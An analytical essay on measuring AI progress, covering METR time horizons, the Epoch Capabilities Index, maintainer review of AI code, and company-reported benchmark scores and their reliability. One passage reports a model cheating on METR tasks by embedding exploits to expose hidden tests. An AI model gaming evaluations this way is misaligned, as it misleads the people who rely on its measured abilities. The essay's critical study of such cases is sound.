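By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was still few long tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

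METR added longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. To convert this to a yearly rate, divide 12 months by 3.6 to get the number of doublings:

2^(12 / 3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

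By METR's estimate, horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Cotra says that from 2019 through 2025 they doubled a little less than twice a year, which is somewhat less than fourfold annual growth. As a rough check, the longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and a rise to 27 hours over the next 20 months is about sevenfold growth a year. This check is cruder than METR's estimate because it compares only two points, measured on different sets of tasks, but the result is still well above the older rate.

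The uncertainty in single measurements also affects forecasts. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which was close to the original guess.

### How far to trust the doubling time

An error in the human timings can make every horizon wrong without changing the growth rate. If the contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain timings and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Changing a doubling time of 3.6 months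 by 10% either way would give growth of between eightfold and thirteenfold a year.

METR's data support a claim about pace better than a claim about a model's time horizon, the exact length of task it can do. This is the reverse of the problem with raw scores. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

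An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. The human times recorded for the longest tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Human working time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could distort comparisons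 of early and recent progress, but it can't explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the longest horizon had already passed 30 minutes by then.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, these methods will also affect the measured pace of progress.

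### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. A single benchmark soon becomes saturated, but neighbouring generations of AI models have usually been tested on some of the same benchmarks. A statistical model can use these overlaps to put all the AI models and benchmarks on one scale, much as a school could compare two classes that took different exams if some pupils had taken both.

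The method comes from the theory of educational testing. For each pairing of a model with a benchmark, it assumes:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

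Like the Celsius scale, the ECI has two fixed points, but fixing two points doesn't make the units between them equal. The ECI's units are equal only if real scores follow this particular curve. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and fit the same scores equally well. The index solves the problem of saturated benchmarks but only partly answers Lewis's objection.

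Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) measured progress with the ECI, METR's time horizons and two indices built for the study, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from a coding test called WeirdML. It compared eight possible shapes of progress, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. It fitted each shape to the earlier data and checked how well the shape predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

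On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines fit the data best, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the analysis gives much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it gives for any precise rate.

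WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies may not have trained models for those conditions. The analysis could also easily have missed a change, because only about a year of WeirdML data predated reasoning models.

The measures that did speed up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. They are good evidence of acceleration in those fields. (METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, with a range that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as about 1.3 to 3 times, also refers to gains on the ECI, so the same doubt about units applies.)

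### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update also included work that a computer can't easily mark. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

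METR still found improvement. It rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet this standard even if METR's staff would not want to use it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the App Store experiment, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Kapoor said a fuller understanding would need much more research.

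In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that sceptics confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. One of his examples is LMCA, a test from the nonprofit Redwood Research that compares the scores models and experts give to more than a thousand conceptual arguments. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd is right about the distinction, and LMCA is good evidence that models are improving at this kind of judgment. The projected date is less certain because it assumes the last part of the gap will be no harder to close than the earlier parts.

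Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates time horizons from ECI scores and compares them with data on how AI performs real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates implied.

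METR had already said that it expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so gaps of this size don't contradict its measurements. Horizons at 80% are also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as assigned, as Naam discusses. If β is 1 and a tenth of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by half and the 50% horizon by a fifth. If more than a fifth are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. Naam's data are still a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can be trusted with 27-hour jobs. They are weaker evidence about pace, because the four months from June to October are only slightly longer than one of METR's doubling times.

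### One dataset and two verdicts

People who agree on a scale can still draw opposite conclusions about pace if there are too few measurements. This happened with a March 2026 METR study of whether code that passes an automatic grader is good enough for a real project. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests have flaws.

Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The automatic grader had passed 265 of these changes and failed 31. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. For each one, they said whether they would accept it or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason.

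Maintainers can disagree about whether a change is good, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was an average of 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and there was a gap in all three projects. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the grader. Some had poor code quality, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after review.

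METR also estimated that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate. The standard error was 5.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 point faster to 20 points slower. When METR included only models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one project, scikit-learn, the estimate showed the acceptance rate rising faster than the pass rate. METR rightly called the evidence for a slower rise in acceptance weak.

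The choice of units affects this result too. Without the adjustment for the human baseline, the difference is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which looks conclusive. The adjustment divides the acceptance rates by 68%, which raises both the rates and their yearly growth by almost half.

Out of the 95 issues in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the grader on 30, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, Claude Opus 4 on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. A straight line through these results rises by about 28 percentage points a year. METR's estimate therefore implies that adjusted acceptance was also rising, but more slowly, by about 18 points a year.

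A reader who reanalysed the acceptance rates concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The reader used *leave-one-out cross-validation* to compare three curves: a gentle upward slope, a step up in late 2024 with no change before or after, and a flat line. This method involves hiding one model's result, fitting the curve to the others, predicting the hidden result, and repeating this for each model. The reader reported the errors as Brier scores, so lower is better.

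| Curve | Error score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle upward slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step up in late 2024 | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

These scores are poor evidence that acceptance rates had stopped rising in early 2025, though the reader took them as support for that view. The flat line scored best, but a flat line has no step in late 2024 either. The reader was inclined to accept that step, and the automatic grader's results support it, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 21 more issues than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method therefore ranked "no change" first even over a period when the reader thought there had been a change.

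The test lacks *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Only one of the five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out before the supposed step, so when the analyst hides it, no data remain for estimating the lower level. The sloping line has a similar problem, because the analyst must then use four models released within about seven months of one another to predict a result from eight months before the earliest of them.

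This method can reliably detect only a steep trend. Suppose results typically fall about 9 points from the true trend, which is roughly what the flat line's error score implies. With these five release dates, a sloping line would have a lower expected error than a flat one only if acceptance were rising by more than about 17 points a year. METR's results imply a rise of about 18, so the flat line could easily have the lower error even if METR's estimate were exactly right.

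Results from the four 2025 models alone don't settle the matter either. If maintainers would have accepted about a quarter of each model's 95 solutions, sampling error alone gives the estimated yearly change a margin of about 19 points in either direction. Identical acceptance rates for all four models would therefore be compatible with no progress or with rapid progress. These data don't establish a steady rise during 2025, so the reader had reason to doubt one, but the data don't establish a halt either.

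The data also end with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The reader acknowledged that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for newer models, so "over a year" depended partly on assuming that nothing had changed since.

### Data that would decide the matter

A larger version of METR's study could show whether models' code is becoming more acceptable to maintainers, and how fast. It would need several models from before 2025 and several from after Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferably the best available at regular intervals. The models would need comparable harnesses and effort, and would have to work on issues too recent to be in any model's training data. The same blinded maintainers would have to judge all the models' work.

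To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 20% to 30% between two models, researchers would need about 290 issues per model, three times as many as METR used. They could use fewer if both models attempted the same issues. Before starting, they should say how small an improvement would count as no real progress. If the results then ruled out any larger improvement, researchers would have evidence that progress had stopped, not just a failure to find a trend.

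The study would have better units if it measured human time instead of acceptance rates. METR suggests comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change, including review and revision. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted a related method. It randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One task and two models can't establish a trend, but researchers could repeat the trial with each new generation of models to see whether the speed-ups grow.

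## What companies choose to report

The first scores for a new AI model usually come from the company that made it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that developers now define the state of the art largely through press releases and blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers. A *self-reported result* is a score or achievement that a company publishes about its own system. Such a result may be wrong. It may also be accurate but chosen over other scores that looked worse, or accurate but badly described, for example if the company tested a different version of the model from the one it released. A result can have one of these problems without the others, so it helps to check for each separately.

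### Accuracy

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions, with scores from its own runs of the same eight models, each from a different developer. The standard error is Epoch AI's estimate of the uncertainty in its own score.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
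| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. This is good evidence that developers did not make up much higher scores. But with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, Epoch AI's method could flag a published score only if it was about 4 to 6 points too high. If a developer had added 3 points to its score, a check with a standard error of 2.7 points would have caught it only about one time in five.

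Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all eight was 0.7 points. Chance could easily produce this, since eight coin flips give six or more heads about 14% of the time. Mistral's score came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Without it, six of seven were higher, by 1.1 points on average. Seven coin flips give six or more heads about 6% of the time, so this result is only suggestive. Given Epoch AI's standard errors, the results are consistent with anything from no inflation to an average inflation of about 2.5 points.

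A comparison of a company's score with Epoch AI's could detect much smaller differences if each side averaged many runs. Most of the standard error seems to come from chance in which questions are on the test, since that alone would give an uncertainty of about 3.1 points for a model that gets 73% of 198 questions right. Both sides use the same questions, so this chance affects both scores alike.

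GPQA is also easy to report accurately, because it is multiple choice and needs only a simple harness. A coding test requires more choices about how to run it, so the company's figure can differ more from everyone else's. When the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, he got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter (2025) concludes that OpenAI had tweaked the benchmark in a way that could perhaps be justified but made comparisons with other systems meaningless. As with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, both numbers could be accurate for the conditions that produced them.

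### Selection

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that eleven leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements. More than a third appeared in just one release. Even the most popular test, the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer who wants to compare two new models will often find few tests that both companies reported.

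This pattern is consistent with cherry-picking but does not prove it. The releases included models for images, sound and video, which need their own tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so companies had little time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which companies often report more. Most importantly, they could not see scores that companies obtained but did not publish.

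Selective reporting can make a new model look better than the old one even when it isn't. Suppose a company runs two equally good models on 20 tests, and the differences in their scores vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The company then publishes only the tests on which the new model did best.

| Tests published | Average gain they suggest |
|---|---|
| Best 1 of 20 | 3.7 points |
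| Best 5 of 20 | 2.4 points |
| Best 10 of 20 | 1.5 points |
| All 20 | 0 |

Every published number would be accurate, and an independent re-run with the same questions and settings might well produce nearly the same ones. The company would almost always have five gains to report, because the chance that at least five of the 20 tests show some gain is over 99%. If it had named its five tests before running them, an average gain of 2.4 points would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

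Selection of this kind matters most when models are close in performance. A model that was truly 20 points better on every test would appear about 22 points better on its best five, which wouldn't badly mislead anyone. The distortion is larger when a model's real gains are uneven. If a company has improved its model only at mathematics and reports mostly mathematics tests, any re-run will confirm its results, but readers will still get a false idea of the model's overall progress.

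### Labels and home-made tests

Companies also choose what to call a test. The creators of LiveCodeBench describe it as a benchmark of coding ability, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of releases presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "cost-efficient intelligence". Nothing about the score changes when a company relabels it, but a reader who sees a high mark for "reasoning" will probably draw a wider conclusion than one who sees the same mark for coding. (One person did most of the sorting of benchmarks into categories for the study, so another might count differently, but the companies' own words are on record.)

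Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. More than half of the 36 came out in 2025. A company that writes a test can choose tasks that its model does well, perhaps without meaning to, and its researchers have seen the questions. Companies also have decent reasons to write tests, because older ones saturate and a company may know better than an academic what its customers ask for. If rivals also report scores on a company's test, they probably don't think it favours that company's models. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, for example, and its competitors reported scores on it for over a year.

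Companies seem to keep reporting results on a test after faults are found in it. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in that year's announcements came after FutureHouse's report. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or for safety problems such as vulnerability to malicious instructions. Companies usually put bias and safety results in model cards, which fewer people read.

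### Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 a well-known score turned out to belong to a model that Meta had not released. The score came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its organisers, LMArena, turn the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates how strong each competitor is from who beats whom. On the usual scale:

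chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, the head of its generative AI group advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (Willison, 2025). Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model "was a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests, which showed that the experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

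Meta replied that it experimented with all sorts of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. These points give Meta some defence, but a weak one, because it used the experimental version's rating, which was accurate for that version, to promote a family of models whose public members had not achieved it.

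Maverick was a decent model for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at its release, and the GPQA score Meta reported was within 3 points of the one Epoch AI measured. Despite the Arena affair, Meta probably did not make up its other numbers.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to launch his own company, went further. He told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. His account is credible because it agrees with what LMArena had already shown. On its own, it would be weaker evidence than an insider's admission usually is, because he was leaving and had other complaints about how Meta ran its AI work, so he had less reason than most insiders to protect the company.

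### The *Leaderboard Illusion* dispute

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena itself gave large companies an advantage. They combined data on two million contests and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of their models under false names. Meta had tested 27 before launching Llama 4, and Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. A company could release its best-rated version and leave the other ratings unpublished.

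Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the gain from testing multiple versions. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

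LMArena was right about the simulation. For a company to gain 100 points by picking the best of ten versions, the versions' ratings must have a standard deviation of about 65 points. To gain 50 points from the best of twenty, it must be about 27. But the two sides were also measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points include only the gain from luck, which shrinks as people cast more votes. Singh and colleagues also counted the gain from real differences between versions, which lasts.

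They tested both effects on the live site with models from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. Two identical copies of one model got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can submit many copies and publish only the highest rating can benefit from this noise, at least until enough new votes arrive. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap suggests that real versions vary by roughly the smaller of the two amounts assumed in the simulation, although one pair is very little evidence.

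LMArena argued that helping companies find the best version of their model is a good thing, and that any large gain must come from a better model. This is true if "better" means that Arena voters prefer it, but Singh and colleagues have some evidence that such a model may not be much better in other ways. They trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts whose results closely track Arena rankings. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much the same training would raise a rating from human voters. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can improve on this style of test without improving much elsewhere.

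Some of the argument was about what counts as an open model. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena, not the 8.8% that it attributed to the paper. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately from those whose makers release only the finished weights. By their figures, 61.4% of the data went to proprietary companies, which leaves 38.6% for open models of both kinds, close to LMArena's number.

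LMArena promised to state explicitly that any developer may test several versions of a model. It also promised that if a developer tested more than ten in parallel, it would mark the published rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the rating. But companies can still keep other ratings hidden, although Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish all of them. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response avoided this point, because the hidden ratings would also help the public judge how well each company was doing.

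### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it, under strict instructions to keep them secret. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems. No other model had solved more than about 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released around the same time, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

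In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many contributors to the benchmark had not known about the funding. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and, according to Fortune (2025), said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier.

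OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Besiroglu also wrote as if the held-back set already protected the benchmark, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

In a reply quoted by the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, a member of OpenAI's staff said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. The order matters because a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping those that score well. If his account is correct, having the answers did not help o3, but outsiders had no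 way to check it.

The economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI was certainly not going to let Glazer make an independent assessment of o3. He was wrong. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI tested it and published a score of about 10%. Crouse notes in *OpenAI’s o3* that although Epoch AI ran the test independently, OpenAI still owned the benchmark's content.

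A drop from 25% to 10% could have causes other than a false claim. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI said at the time that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computing on each problem. Epoch AI said that OpenAI might have used a better harness, and that the two tests used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290. ARC Prize said that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December, and that every version on sale used less computing than that one.

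OpenAI's 25% was most likely accurate for a more expensive system than the o3 it later sold. The score was therefore fair evidence of what AI could do in December 2024, but a poor guide to what customers would get the following April.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) are harsher. They treat FrontierMath and Llama 4 as warnings that powerful companies use benchmarks for their own ends, and say that OpenAI's deal with Epoch AI "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Keeping the funding secret was a serious failure, because it hid a good reason for doubt from readers and from the people who wrote the problems. But Epoch AI kept the right to test any model and publish the results, and it used that right. The funding is no longer hidden, and Our World in Data now mentions it alongside the scores.

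### Industry-funded trials in medicine

Researchers know more about how money affects results in medicine, because drug companies submit trials to regulators even when they never publish them. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, while the FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 registered trials (51%) positive.

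Companies and researchers left out some trials and described others too favourably, which was enough to give a misleading picture even without falsified measurements. Baack and colleagues found grounds to worry about similar selection and labelling in AI.

In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled many comparisons of industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors may design comparisons that favour their own product, such as testing a drug against too low a dose of a rival's. They may also be good at choosing drugs that work, in which case part of the difference is not bias.

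False scores should be easier to catch in AI than in drug research, because anyone with access to a model can usually repeat a benchmark run in days, while repeating a drug trial can take years. Hidden results are harder to catch in AI, because outside researchers have no list of the tests that companies ran and left out of their announcements. Turner and colleagues could count the missing drug trials because the FDA had a file on each one. Since 2005, leading medical journals have also generally required researchers to register trials before they enrol patients.

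### How far to discount an interested source

How far to discount a company's score depends largely on who could expose a false one. When a model is on sale and a test is public, rivals and customers can re-run the test, and a rival would gain by exposing a false score. This may be why Epoch AI found so little inflation on GPQA. People also discovered the problems with o1's coding score and with Llama 4 this way. Exposure is much less likely when the company has not released the model, as with o3 in December 2024, or keeps the harness or the questions private. Re-running the tests a company reported also can't reveal the tests it left out.

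When a company reports a public model's score on a standard test, a reader can take the score as roughly right but ignore any lead of 2 or 3 points, which inflation, selection or noise could explain. A lead of 20 points needs a different explanation, such as contamination or a special harness, and the reader should look for one before dismissing the lead. Readers should trust a score much less, however high it is, if it comes from the company's own private test of a model nobody else can use.

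Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. American courts admit some second-hand statements that they would otherwise exclude, on the ground that a reasonable person would not say something so damaging to themselves unless they believed it. Suppose a company would admit a serious fault in its model 30% of the time if the model had one, and would report one 1% of the time if it did not. An admission would then have a likelihood ratio of 30, and should raise an observer's probability that the fault exists from 50% to 97%. Silence should lower it only from 50% to 41%, because most companies with the fault would also have kept quiet.

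Besiroglu's apology is a clear example, since it damaged Epoch AI's reputation and he had no obvious reason to make it up. Other cases are less clear. OpenAI's audits of coding tests showed that its own model had memorised answers, but they also gave the company a reason to drop a benchmark on which progress had slowed. A warning that a model is alarmingly capable may look like an admission while also advertising the model. Baack and colleagues make a similar point about GPQA. Because the benchmark came from research on supervising AI, a high score hints that people can no longer check the model's answers, which adds to its mystique.

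Critics have interests as well. Singh and colleagues disclosed that Cohere competes on the Arena against the companies they criticised, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. Academic critics can also select their evidence. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications and found recurring complaints about misaligned incentives and companies gaming their results. But they included only work that was mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, so their review is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

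Outside evaluators may depend on companies for money or for access to models, and some let companies redact their reports. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, which is a reason to look closely at Epoch AI's finding that companies report their GPQA scores accurately. Yet Epoch AI published a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's headline figure. Publishing it was not wholly against Epoch AI's interest, because the criticism in January had damaged its reputation for independence. The score is still better evidence than the same number would have been from one of OpenAI's rivals.

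## Outside testers and the access they depend on

Epoch AI could check o3's mathematics score because OpenAI eventually released o3 to customers. Customers can't check how well an unreleased model performs, or how fast a company's research is moving. Outside testers can investigate these things only with the company's permission, and the company usually limits what they may see and publish.

### Four levels of access

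The simplest check is an *independent re-run*, in which someone other than the model's maker repeats a published test. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do this routinely, and they need only a customer's access and money for computing. A re-run can establish that a published score is roughly right for the model on sale, but not whether the questions were in the model's training data, because the tester uses the same questions. The tester also has to trust that the company gives testers the same model as everyone else.

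Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has been building its own hacking tests since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model made significant gains on simulated multi-step attacks. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Readers have to trust the tester that private tasks are sound, because faults like those in SWE-Bench Pro could go unnoticed for years in a test that nobody else can read. The tester also has to trust the company not to keep the questions, since they usually pass through the company's servers.

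Testing before release lets outsiders examine a model while the company can still change its plans. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and could see the model's reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's own tests could expose a large exaggeration on the tasks they covered, but it had to take most of the 212 scores on trust. Ten days is also little time to elicit a model's abilities, so failure on a task would be weak evidence that the model couldn't do it.

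Evaluators who work inside a company can study records of things that testing a model would not reveal, such as the growth of the company's computing power or the scores of models it never released. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such evaluators can examine claims about the company itself, but they have to trust that its records are complete and its staff are candid.

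Outside testers who can see a company's reasoning can find errors in it even when the conclusion is right. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had drawn too much from a small survey. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

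### Who pays and who controls publication

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies. AISI funds METR and partners with it, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is probably not METR's main constraint.

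Artificial Analysis is a commercial company, and Epoch AI has taken paid work from OpenAI. AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so they don't rely on AI companies for money, but they are still exposed to politics. CAISI, for example, is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry.

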